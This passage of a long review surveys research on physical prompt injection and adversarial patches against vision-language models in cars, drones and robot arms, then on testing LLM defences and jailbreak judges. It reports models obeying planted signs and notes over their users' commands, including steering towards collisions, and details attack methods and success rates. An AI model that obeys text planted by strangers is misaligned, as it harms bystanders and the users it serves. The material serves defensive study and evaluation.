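The aim of the search is to find one sign that works in many pictures. Burbano and colleagues also fitted a separate sign to each landing picture, for an attacker who knows exactly what the drone will see. This raised GPT-4o's error rate on those pictures from 72.8% to 84.4%. On new pictures, the error rate was 48.4% with the fitted signs and 71.4% with the general one.

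A sign chosen by searching over a single picture may work only because of some accident of that view, such as the colour of the wall behind it. Suppose sign A works only in the first of ten views, and sign B works in seven of the others. An attacker who has only the first view will choose A, which fails in the other nine, while an attacker who has all ten will choose B, which fails in three. Since a drone's exact position is hard to predict, a sign that works across many views is the more realistic threat, and a study that reports only signs fitted to a single view will overstate the danger.

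### Noticing the danger and driving on

The models in these tests also generated reasons for their decisions. In one example from the corridor, GPT-4o described the robotic car ahead, read the sign on it, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told its own vehicle to proceed, citing the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

In the simulated flight, the model chose the roof with the sign because the other roof, though it looked empty, had nothing marking it as safe. In a street scene, DriveLM still detected the pedestrians and other vehicles but chose to turn left across the crossing, and its explanation was that the turn followed the traffic signals.

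If these explanations are accurate, the model recognises objects correctly and goes wrong later, when it weighs what it has seen against what it has read. Training it to recognise pedestrians better would then do little against the sign, although it would help against the patch on the bus shelter, which hides the pedestrian. As in the surgical study, though, the written reasons may not be the real ones, and these are a few examples that the researchers chose to print. They don't report how often the model mentioned the danger before ignoring it.

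The explanations also suggest that the model doesn't always take the sign as an order. In the landing example, it treated the sign's false statement as evidence about the roof. A rule against obeying instructions from strangers might not cover that case, because a statement that something is safe isn't an instruction.

### Attackers who know more, and attackers who know less

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024), which Burbano and colleagues used for comparison, gives the attacker more information, namely the exact picture and the exact question. A language model chooses a plausible wrong answer and a natural place for it, such as a wall or a T-shirt, and an image generator adds the words to the scene. In preliminary tests on LLaVA, words worked best when they suited both the question and the scene and were near the object that the question was about.

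Averaged over six sets of questions, the added words raised the rate at which GPT-4o's answers counted as attack successes from 15.8% to 33.8%. On questions about driving, the rate rose from 47.1% to 73.4%. The scoring was lenient, since nearly half the driving answers counted as successes without an attack. Simply writing the words across the middle of the picture gave 50.9%, so most of the increase came from choosing the text and where to put it. Cao and colleagues printed their words and photographed them in real scenes in only four cases.

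When Burbano and colleagues applied SceneTAP to their own three tasks, it did worse than their signs on all of them. With GPT-4o, its success rate was 77.0% for tracking, 55.7% for driving and 6.3% for landing. Part of the gap comes from a difference in effort, because SceneTAP gets one attempt at each picture, while the CHAI search tries many signs on the target model and keeps what works. SceneTAP also tries to make the words look as if they belong in the scene, which the CHAI search doesn't attempt.

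*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who can't query the vehicle's system, doesn't know what its user will ask, and knows little more than the system's name. In the paper's method, called PPIA, the attacker chooses among candidate texts by checking how reliably a different model can read them. The attacker also uses a version of CLIP to estimate which parts of a scene a model will attend to, and puts the text there.

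Ling and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, mostly released in 2024, in a simulated city and simulated buildings. The models answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions. GPT-4o followed the planted text in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the task and the simulator, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 16% to 35%. They suspect that Haiku followed it less often because it is poor at reading text in pictures.

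They then put printed text on bags, books and walls in front of a camera-equipped ground vehicle, and six models followed the printed instructions in 80% to 98% of navigation tests. Distance, angle and blur affected the results much more than darkness did. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Condition | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 93% at 1 metre | 36% at 5 metres |
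| Viewing angle | 93% from straight ahead | 12% from 60 degrees |
| Blur from rough ground | 93% on smooth floors | 30% on uneven grass |
| Light | 98% by day | 95% at night |

A car at 30 mph covers five metres in less than half a second, so an attacker trying to influence it would need a much larger sign. The language of the text also mattered for GPT-4 Turbo, which followed English text 98% of the time but Chinese, French and Spanish text only 19% to 24% of the time. GPT-4o followed text in those three languages nearly as often as in English.

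These high rates may overstate how well an attacker can do without most of what the CHAI attacker knows, because Ling and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appears in the reply. A model that mentions the word while refusing the order would count as hijacked. Their main worked example also asks the system to stop what it is doing, which is a nuisance but usually safer than driving into an obstacle. The CHAI attack faces a stricter test because it has to produce one particular wrong decision that the picture contradicts.

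### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither Burbano and colleagues nor Ling and colleagues tested the models that have replaced it. The closest evidence comes from *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs taken through a pair of smart glasses with printed text in view. In one task the model had to say which way the exit was, and in another whether a path leading to stairs was safe.

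| Model | Wrong direction to the exit | Stairs reported as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 61.5% |

Being newer or larger didn't protect a model. The same model could be immune in one task and fail most of the time in the other, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

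GPT-4o's score of 0% for directions can't be compared directly with its results in the corridor, because the scoring was different. Li and colleagues counted a wrong direction as a successful attack only if the model did not say that the direction came from the text. GPT-4o's reply in the corridor would have failed that test, because it named the sign as its reason. The rule makes sense for glasses, because the wearer can hear the reason and doubt it, but there may be nobody to do that in a car that acts on its own.

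In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the CHAI results. In those tests, the model answers a question about what the vehicle should do, without any user command that conflicts with the sign. They gave seven models an explicit command and a picture containing text that contradicted it. Some of the text was misleading and some was a useful warning.

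With no defence, GPT-4o followed the misleading text 8.0% of the time and the useful warnings 65.0% of the time. For GPT-5, the rates were 0% and 3.7% respectively, although it could read both. A user's command therefore seems to give some protection, but the attack was also much weaker because it was plain white text in a corner of the picture. Better wording raised GPT-4o's rate to 28.7% in an image-editing task. When Chang and colleagues repeated the CHAI rooftop case on a Qwen model, the sign still sent the drone to the occupied roof.

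GPT-5's result would offer little reassurance on a road. In one driving scene, an undefended model told to drive forward ignored a sign saying the road was closed.

### Defences that leave the real signs readable

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model. Ling and colleagues found that this gave the strongest protection, but it also hides the signs that a vehicle needs. Masking only suspicious keywords kept more of the useful text but stopped fewer attacks. Burbano and colleagues point out that a driverless car also has to understand road workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs. It can't know in advance who they will be, so requiring proof of origin for every sign wouldn't work on a public street.

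A filter can instead try to judge each piece of text. Li and colleagues had a language model score how likely each piece was to be a malicious instruction, and blurred those with high scores. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, this cut the rate of wrong directions from 100% to 11.5%. They tested the filter on the signs they had already made, not on signs reworded to get past it. A sign that merely states a falsehood, like the one on the roof, might also get a low score.

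Burbano and colleagues think a vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation, and Chang and colleagues built a system that attempts this in three steps. The first call to the model lists any text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's command and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third uses that classification to plan the action. With GPT-5, the rate of following misleading text stayed at 0% and the rate of heeding useful warnings rose from 3.7% to 97.0%. They also tested a filter on GPT-4o that removed every visible instruction, and it brought both rates to zero. Chang and colleagues concede that the delay from making three calls instead of one could be a problem in driving.

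### What a commercial vehicle might add

None of these studies tested a commercial car or drone. The CHAI signs have to mislead only a model that receives camera pictures, but many vehicles also carry radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Neither sensor interprets text, so both would still detect the car ahead. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking that works separately from the software that plans the route. In the corridor test, such a brake might have stopped the robotic car regardless of the model's output. It would help less against a sign that makes a drone follow the wrong car, because there is no imminent collision to prevent.

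An attacker might also need only one successful reading if the car stores signs in memory, as some of the commercial cars on the car park roof did.

According to Ling and colleagues, vision-language models are still too slow for driving tasks that require an immediate reaction for safety, so developers mostly use them to describe scenes and give advice. A printed sign is therefore more likely to endanger a slow robot or a drone choosing where to land than a fast-moving car. That could change as the models get faster, and whether the signs would then work depends on how much the vehicle's other systems rely on the model's output.

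## Printed notes and patterned objects that mislead robot arms

Software commonly turns a camera picture into a robot arm's movement in one of two ways. A vision-language model can write a plan in words, naming an object to pick up and a place to put it, and leave the movement to other software. Alternatively, a single model can turn the picture and the user's command straight into motor commands. An attacker can mislead the planner with a legible note, much as printed signs misdirect cars and drones. The direct kind of model can also fail because of a patterned ball or mat that carries no message.

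### Notes on a sorting table

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as planners for a robot arm. Plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets sat on a table next to the arm, with a camera overhead. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. A printed note lay just below the baskets. The researchers sent the models photographs of the table with a command, and each model replied with an item, a basket, a list of steps and a brief reason. The arm never moved, so the results count only wrong plans.

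The researchers wrote 20 notes, five of each kind:

- **Plain labels** marked the spot as a collection point or something similar, without giving an order.
- **New rules** replaced the sorting rule, for example by sending all food to one basket.
- **Claims of authority** posed as a system update, an operator's order or a safety notice.
- **Contradictions** opposed the command directly, for example by forbidding the correct basket.

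They also varied the command. One version told the model to put a fruit in the blue basket, another specified a banana, and the third stated the whole sorting rule and asked the model to begin with a fruit. With three arrangements of the table and a harmless greeting added to the 20 attack notes, this made 567 combinations of model, command, table and note. The researchers ran each ten times, for 5,670 trials. They had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the 1,800 attack trials per model probably provide little more evidence than running each of the 180 different attacks once.

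An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket the attacker intended. This happened in 27.0% of trials for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never led to a wrong plan of this kind.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o, basket named | GPT-4o, rule stated | Gemini, basket named | Gemini, rule stated | Qwen, basket named | Qwen, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
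| Plain label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New rule | 0% | 20.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Claim of authority | 56.7% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Contradiction | 20.0% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 46.7% | 7.3% | 9.3% |

Plain labels failed every time. Samarakoon and colleagues point out that the command always gave a destination or a rule, and a label doesn't contradict either. A model can treat part of the table as a collection point and still put the banana in the blue basket. The wording may also have mattered, because the model had to answer with a colour and none of the five labels named one, while 12 of the other 15 notes did.

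Notes that gave a new rule worked only when the command also stated a rule. The model has nothing to work out when the command names the blue basket, but it has to apply a rule to the fruit, and the note offers a different rule to apply. The researchers conclude that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite, but it may matter just as much that the model has to work out which basket to use. They did not test a command with neither a rule nor a basket, such as "put the fruit where it belongs", which would have separated the two explanations.

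More detailed commands did not generally protect the models. When the command named the banana as well as the basket, GPT-4o's overall rate rose from 19.2% to 30.0%.

Notes that claimed authority worked best. One written as an operator's order to use only the green basket succeeded 80% of the time, averaged over the three models. Another, reporting that the blue basket was out of service, succeeded 89% of the time with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini and 3% with Qwen. A human worker might well have believed that note too. In Chang and colleagues' tests on signs, heeding a useful warning counted as the right answer, but nothing in a photograph shows whether the operator or an intruder left the note.

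### Noticing a note and obeying it

The researchers searched each model's stated reason for words that referred to the note. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned it. The success rate is therefore very nearly the product of two other rates:

success ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

An exact formula would add the attacks that succeeded without a mention, but there were almost none.

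| Model | Mentions the note | Complies, given a mention | Product | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini have similar attack success rates for different reasons. Gemini mentioned notes more often but rejected a larger share of them, sometimes writing that the user's task took precedence. Qwen's rate is lower mostly because it complied with fewer of the notes it mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned notes about 1.5 times as often as Qwen, and its compliance rate for those notes was about 3.7 times as high. Qwen mentioned notes 24.2% of the time. If it had complied with them at GPT-4o's rate of 76.7%, its attack success rate would have been the product, about 18.6%.

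Samarakoon and colleagues treat the first factor as a measure of attention, and say GPT-4o avoids being misled mainly because it fails to notice notes. The data don't establish this, because a model that reads a note and silently dismisses it counts the same as one that never sees it. The models also gave their reasons after naming the basket, so a model that had followed a note had a wrong answer to explain and would be likely to mention the note.

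### Warnings, second checks and masked text

The researchers then tried three defences on all 20 notes. The first was a warning in the prompt to ignore instructions that appear in the scene. The second was a separate call to the same model, which received the photograph, the command and the proposed plan, and could correct the plan. The third used text-recognition software to find any writing in the photograph and cover it with a plain colour before the model received the picture.

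| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning nearly solved the problem for Gemini but not for GPT-4o. When the command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time, one saying that the blue basket was out of service and one forbidding its use. The model doing the second check sees the same note, a weakness that Clusmann and colleagues also found with medical images. The check still removed at least 85% of the successful attacks, perhaps because the model only had to decide whether the plan followed the command. The plans it missed came mostly from notes that claimed authority.

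Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, and none of the defences made the models worse at sorting coloured plastic fruit, but that task requires no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues mention warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging and medicine labels as places where a robot has to read. If two white boxes of pills differ only in the printed name, they look the same after masking, and a robot told to fetch one can only guess. The warning causes a milder version of this problem because it also applies to genuine notices.

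Masking also depends on the software finding the text, so handwriting or faint lettering that the model can read but the software can't detect would stay unmasked. The researchers did not rewrite any notes to get past the defences, and they leave such attacks to future work.

Plain labels can mislead a robot that uses written words to tell objects apart. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. One program outlined the objects in view, and CLIP, the model that mistook an apple for an iPod, compared each outlined area with the name of the object the robot wanted. The researchers put stickers with that name elsewhere in the home. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%), and the robot often delivered the wrong object.

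To mislead the robot, a label on the sorting table had to change a plan, while a sticker in the simulated home only had to make one area of the picture match a wrong name more closely. The robot in the home then stored that name in a three-dimensional map, so the mistake remained after the sticker left its view. The same can happen with a false sign in a car that remembers signs.

The 59 episodes come from a set of 1,199. The robot failed most of the others without any attack, and Iranmanesh and Liu kept only those in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. They had also added CLIP to the robot, because its standard detector doesn't respond to written words. The rate therefore describes one possible design and not household robots in general.

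### From a picture straight to a movement

A vision-language-action model has no separate planner. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, describe its inputs and outputs, which amount to this:

(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ) = M(Iₜ, l, sₜ)

Iₜ stands for the pictures from the robot's cameras at time t, l for the user's command and sₜ for the robot's state, such as its joint angles. The model outputs a short series of actions, each a list of seven numbers for one arm: three for how far the hand moves in each direction, three for how far it turns, and one that opens or closes the gripper. The arm carries out the actions, the cameras take new pictures, and the model runs again. A wrong movement changes the next pictures, so errors can build up.

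*Action with Visual Primitives* (2026) explains that in a typical model of this kind, any understanding of the scene stays in the internal features. The model doesn't have to write down which object it has found or why it is moving, so there is no written explanation to check for a mention of a note.

An attacker can look for a pattern that changes the seven numbers whenever it is in a camera's view. Like the patterns on altered traffic signs, it can be meaningless to people but has to work when viewed from many positions.

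### A patterned ball

Yang and colleagues printed such a pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm. They attacked Pi0 and RDT, two models that control a two-armed robot, using only the models' outputs, not their weights. They searched for the pattern with SPSA, one of the attacks from the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, and scored small changes to it by running the tasks in a simulator. A change scored higher if the robot failed its task, or if an arm left its normal path or suddenly reversed direction. The search took about a week on one powerful graphics processor.

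They tested the ball on 13 simulated tasks, including opening a laptop and picking up two bottles. Each task had an easy version with a clear table and a hard version with clutter and changing light. The ball lowered the average success rate by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the version. On the easy tasks, Pi0's success rate fell from about three in four to a little over one in three. On the hard tasks, both models fell to about 2%, but they had already failed about two-thirds of the time without the ball, so the loss in percentage points was no greater than on the easy tasks.

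The researchers then 3D-printed the ball and repeated five of the tasks on a real robot. RDT's average success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and Pi0's from 60.2% to 28.4%. These drops were roughly four-fifths as large as those on the same tasks in simulation.

This attacker makes the robot fail but doesn't choose what it does instead. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need a copy of the model to run thousands of times in a simulator. The researchers computed the pattern using the same two models they tested it on. They don't report results for a plain ball of the same size, so some of the drop in performance may come simply from having an unfamiliar object on the table.

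### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

A stranger's ball with a garish pattern might attract attention. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, computed flat patches that look more like ordinary pictures, with a method they call DURA. It uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. DURA starts with a harmless picture, adds some noise and lets the diffusion model remove it, with a small adjustment at each step:

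next version = denoised version − s × g

Here g is the direction in which the robot's actions move away from those the attacker wants, and s is the size of the adjustment. The adjustments push the robot towards the attacker's chosen action, while the diffusion model repeatedly makes the patch look more natural.

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute g directly. An attacker without the weights can estimate g by submitting many slightly different patches and comparing the model's actions, which took about 200,000 queries per patch. Patches made with the weights caused OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, to fail every task on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, while those made without the weights caused it to fail 86.0% of the time.

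Han and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack, even if the robot didn't do what the attacker wanted. They separately measured the share of steps in which the robot performed the attacker's chosen action. This share was 82.0% for an attacker with the model's weights and 67.3% for one without. It was 25.0% with no patch, because a robot arm sometimes performs the same action during normal work. The attacker can therefore control the robot's action to a large extent, though the actions tested were very simple, such as staying still or moving forward.

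In a test on a real arm, the robot had to put a slice of bread in a basket. It stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, but the test covered only one task, and the researchers don't report the number of trials.

The claim that the patches look natural is weaker because it rests on six software measures of image quality, and Fazlija and colleagues had found such measures to be a poor substitute for human judges.

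### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the attacker choose which object the robot should fail with. The attacker puts their patch, a mat 25 cm square, under that object. The same mat works for any object, so the attacker has to compute it only once.

The researchers computed the mat's pattern with full access to one model, FastWAM, and tested it on four others about which the attacker knew almost nothing. FastWAM is a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move. The researchers searched for a pattern that would change the model's internal numbers as much as possible just before they become actions, without aiming for any particular wrong action. With a mat under an object it had to handle, Pi0's success rate on LIBERO fell from 93% to between 24% and 26%, depending on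 which of two versions of the mat they used. When they put the same mats elsewhere on the table, Pi0 still succeeded at least half the time.

A test of whether the attacker can choose which object to target used six tasks that each involved moving two objects, with the mat under the second one. Five models attempted the tasks 300 times with each version of the mat, and finished them 10 times with one version and 7 times with the other. In 87% to 90% of the failed attempts, the robot had handled the first object correctly.

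This result fits the claim, but the order of the work may partly explain it. If a robot usually moves the first object first, any failure late in the task will leave that object in the right place. A fairer test would also put the mat under the first object and count how often the robot still handled the second. The researchers put mats under first objects in their main experiment but report only whether the whole task succeeded.

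They also printed the mats and report that these disrupted a real robot, but they give the numbers only in a supplement. In both settings, the attacker chooses the object but can't control how the robot mishandles it.

### How much harm an ordinary pattern does

For comparison, Han and colleagues tested an ordinary picture and Liu and colleagues tested random colours, neither of which was computed to do harm. Yang and colleagues did not test such a pattern. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the robots completed.

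| Model and study | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Han and colleagues | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% with the weights, 14.0% without |
| π0-FAST, Han and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% with or without the weights |
| FastWAM, Liu and colleagues | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% to 35.3% |
| Pi0, Liu and colleagues | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% to 26.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Liu and colleagues | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% to 50.0% |

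Even an ordinary pattern of random colours cut FastWAM's success rate on the longest tasks from 93% to 42%. A study that compares a computed pattern only with an empty table will therefore overstate the effect of the computation. In these tests, though, the computed patterns did much more harm than the ordinary ones.

The best-documented test on a real arm comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker sees only the beginning of the robot's task and has some access to the model's internals, including its attention maps. The attacker places the patch where the model attends most, and aims only to make the robot fail. With a printed patch 18 cm square in view of the camera, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 attempts in each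 condition. They did not test an ordinary printed square on the real arm. In simulation, ordinary patterns lowered the success rate by between 6 and 33 points on average, so the computed pattern probably caused most of the 50- and 60-point drops.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VLA-Hijack* why such patterns work. To move its hand towards a cup, a model has to know where the hand is, and it may look for its arm in the picture. Researchers had noticed that patches computed only to cause wrong movements tended to look like the joints of a robot arm. If the model mistakes the patch for its arm, it will plan every movement from the wrong starting point.

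A simple test supports this. Fu and colleagues put a plain photograph of a robot arm in view of one version of OpenVLA in simulation, and the failure rate rose from 16.0% to 66.2%. Random noise raised it only to 26.8%. But the same photograph had almost no effect on two other models. A computed patch that also hid the real arm from the model's attention caused failures 88.2% of the time on one of these and 28.2% on the other. The patterned ball worked on both Pi0 and RDT, even though they receive the robot's joint angles as numbers and presumably depend less on finding the arm by sight, so confusion about the arm is probably one cause among several.

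### Patterns that give no instruction

The warning on the sorting table told the model to take instructions only from its user. Such a rule can work on a planner because the planner reads the note as a message and can reject it if it comes from someone else. A patterned ball gives the robot no instruction to reject. The robot is still trying to carry out the user's command, but the pattern interferes with the calculation that turns the scene into a movement, so even a model that obeyed its user perfectly would fail.

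The other two defences also lack the input they need. Text-recognition software finds no text to mask, and a second model has no written plan to compare with the command, only a stream of small movements.

Giving such a model the rule would also be hard. The model receives a short command such as "pick up the cup", and it has learned from demonstrations of tasks, not from rules about whom to obey. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites tests in which these models repeated behaviour that was familiar from similar-looking scenes, even when the command had changed. A sentence telling the model to ignore strange objects would probably have little effect.

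Defences against patterns therefore have to work on the picture or on the model's perception. Cleaning the whole picture barely reduces failures. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the patch made robots fail 81.0% of the time with no defence, 79.2% after JPEG compression and 80.2% after blurring.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that cleans only the suspicious parts of an image. The software looks for places that hold the model's attention for a long time. The robot's own arm also holds attention, so the software uses the joint angles to work out where the arm appears in the image and allow for it. It then tries several small edits on each remaining place, favouring those that draw the model's attention away and make the model more certain of its next action. It checks again as the robot moves. The method requires no retraining.

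The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9% under one of the strongest published attacks, while an older method for removing patches reached 40.8% in the same test. Across four attacks, the rate with the defence ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%, compared with the 76.5% that Han and colleagues measured without an attack. Each decision took about 0.55 seconds, which may be acceptable for a robot putting soup in a basket but too slow for one working next to people. The method also relies on the pattern concentrating the model's attention, and an attacker who knew this could look for a pattern that doesn't.

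## Measuring robustness when the attacker may use any input

Zhu and colleagues tested their robot defence against four published attacks, but a real attacker could print any pattern. Without a pixel budget to limit the possible attacks, a low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the tester stopped searching before finding an attack that works.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is one reason security research on language models may be making no meaningful progress. One of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini, also co-wrote the 2019 guide to testing defences. The paper discusses chatbots and text-based agents, but much of its argument also applies to models that see.

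### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Researchers required attacks on classifiers to stay close to the original image, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting way to make a classifier answer "dog". A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so a jailbreak has no original to stay close to. But if every input counts as a possible attack, someone can type in a harmful text, ask the model to repeat it, and get harmful text back without having found a new weakness.

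The problem is also harder to solve because a word, unlike a pixel value, can't move slightly in the direction that the gradient gives. Researchers who attack chatbots with gradients therefore aim for a substitute goal, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help, and people still find better attacks than software does. Defence is harder too, because adversarial training needs a program that repeatedly finds damaging inputs. Without a good one, developers mostly train against attacks they already know. Proofs of robustness need limits on the attacker, such as the limit on patch size in the masking defence for road signs.

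Evaluation is harder to do well because it now depends on a judge's opinion of the model's reply, on whether the defended model is still useful, and often on a commercial model that outsiders can't inspect.

These difficulties don't affect all visual attacks equally. An attacker can still search pixel by pixel for a patterned ball or an altered photograph, but has to search through words for a sign or pop-up. Success is often clearer than with a jailbreak, because a tester can see whether a car displays the stop sign. Rando and colleagues similarly note that a tester can check whether a prompt injection made an agent send an unauthorised email, but only in a realistic test environment, which is expensive to build.

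### Objections to the argument

One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Rando and colleagues accept that a convincing attack on a real system is valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific progress, though, they recommend narrow problems with formal rules, which the pixel bound once provided. The risk is that a solution won't carry over beyond the narrow problem, as happened with the digit classifier in 2018.

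Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a chatbot can always refuse to give bomb instructions, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent questions. The first argument doesn't apply to most of the visual attacks in earlier sections. A car has to stop for some signs and ignore others, and an agent has to sign in on some pages and not on others.

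Developers might also make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack, and there is good evidence for this. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. Two months later, none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the safeguards may have differed. Rando and colleagues would call this progress on the average case, but not necessarily on the worst case. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker doesn't choose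 inputs at random.

### Fixed attacks and informed attackers

Many researchers test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

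Nasr and colleagues used a loop that proposes inputs, scores them on the defended model, keeps the best and uses the results to propose better ones. They ran it in four ways. The first followed gradients, the second trained a language model to write better attacks, and the third had a language model rewrite the most successful attacks over many generations. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

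| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any outside text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

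Fixed attacks in a standard test had success rates as low as 1% against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Such tests had measured how well the defences handled familiar attacks, which differs from how well they handle an attacker who may use any input. The pop-up study found the same pattern with screenshots.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't mean a typical person would beat the program. It does suggest that a defence should be tested against human attackers before anyone calls it robust. NIST also regards public competitions as a way to find out how secure AI systems are under pressure.

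Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not study how much effort it would take to break each defence. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times more effort could fail their test and still be worth having. They say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that no experiment can prove a defence robust, because researchers can only try hard to break it and fail.

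### Who decides whether an attack worked

A log can show that an agent changed a file, but deciding whether a written reply counts as a success takes judgment. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use software to decide.

The software used to judge a model's replies can determine an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates a forbidden request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The measured success rate was 96.0% using a search for stock refusal phrases, 62.7% using a trained classifier, and 2.7% using a language model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

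A judge's mistakes distort the success rate in a predictable way. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and w the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is then:

measured rate = hα + w(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers defeat 50% of the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

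False successes matter most when real ones are rare. If the true success rate is 1%, and the test counts 90% of real successes (h) and 5% of failures (w) as successes, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false.

Real judges make mistakes on this scale. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with people's on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task recognised 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not a success. Three general chat models recognised only between 6% and 65% of the real successes.

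*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and reports accuracy only slightly better than guessing. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem. However, people labelled only the replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, on which the judges would presumably have done better.

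Several of the visual studies, including those on altered photographs and replaced scenes, also relied on model judges. Human labels have problems too, as the bird-or-bicycle contest showed, but researchers can check a model judge against them.

### Defences that refuse too much

A defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything. If it blocks half of all inputs at random, it halves both successful attacks and useful work. A defence deserves credit only if it stops a larger share of attacks than of ordinary tasks. The retrained pop-up detector, for example, stopped every attack in its test but also raised many false alarms.

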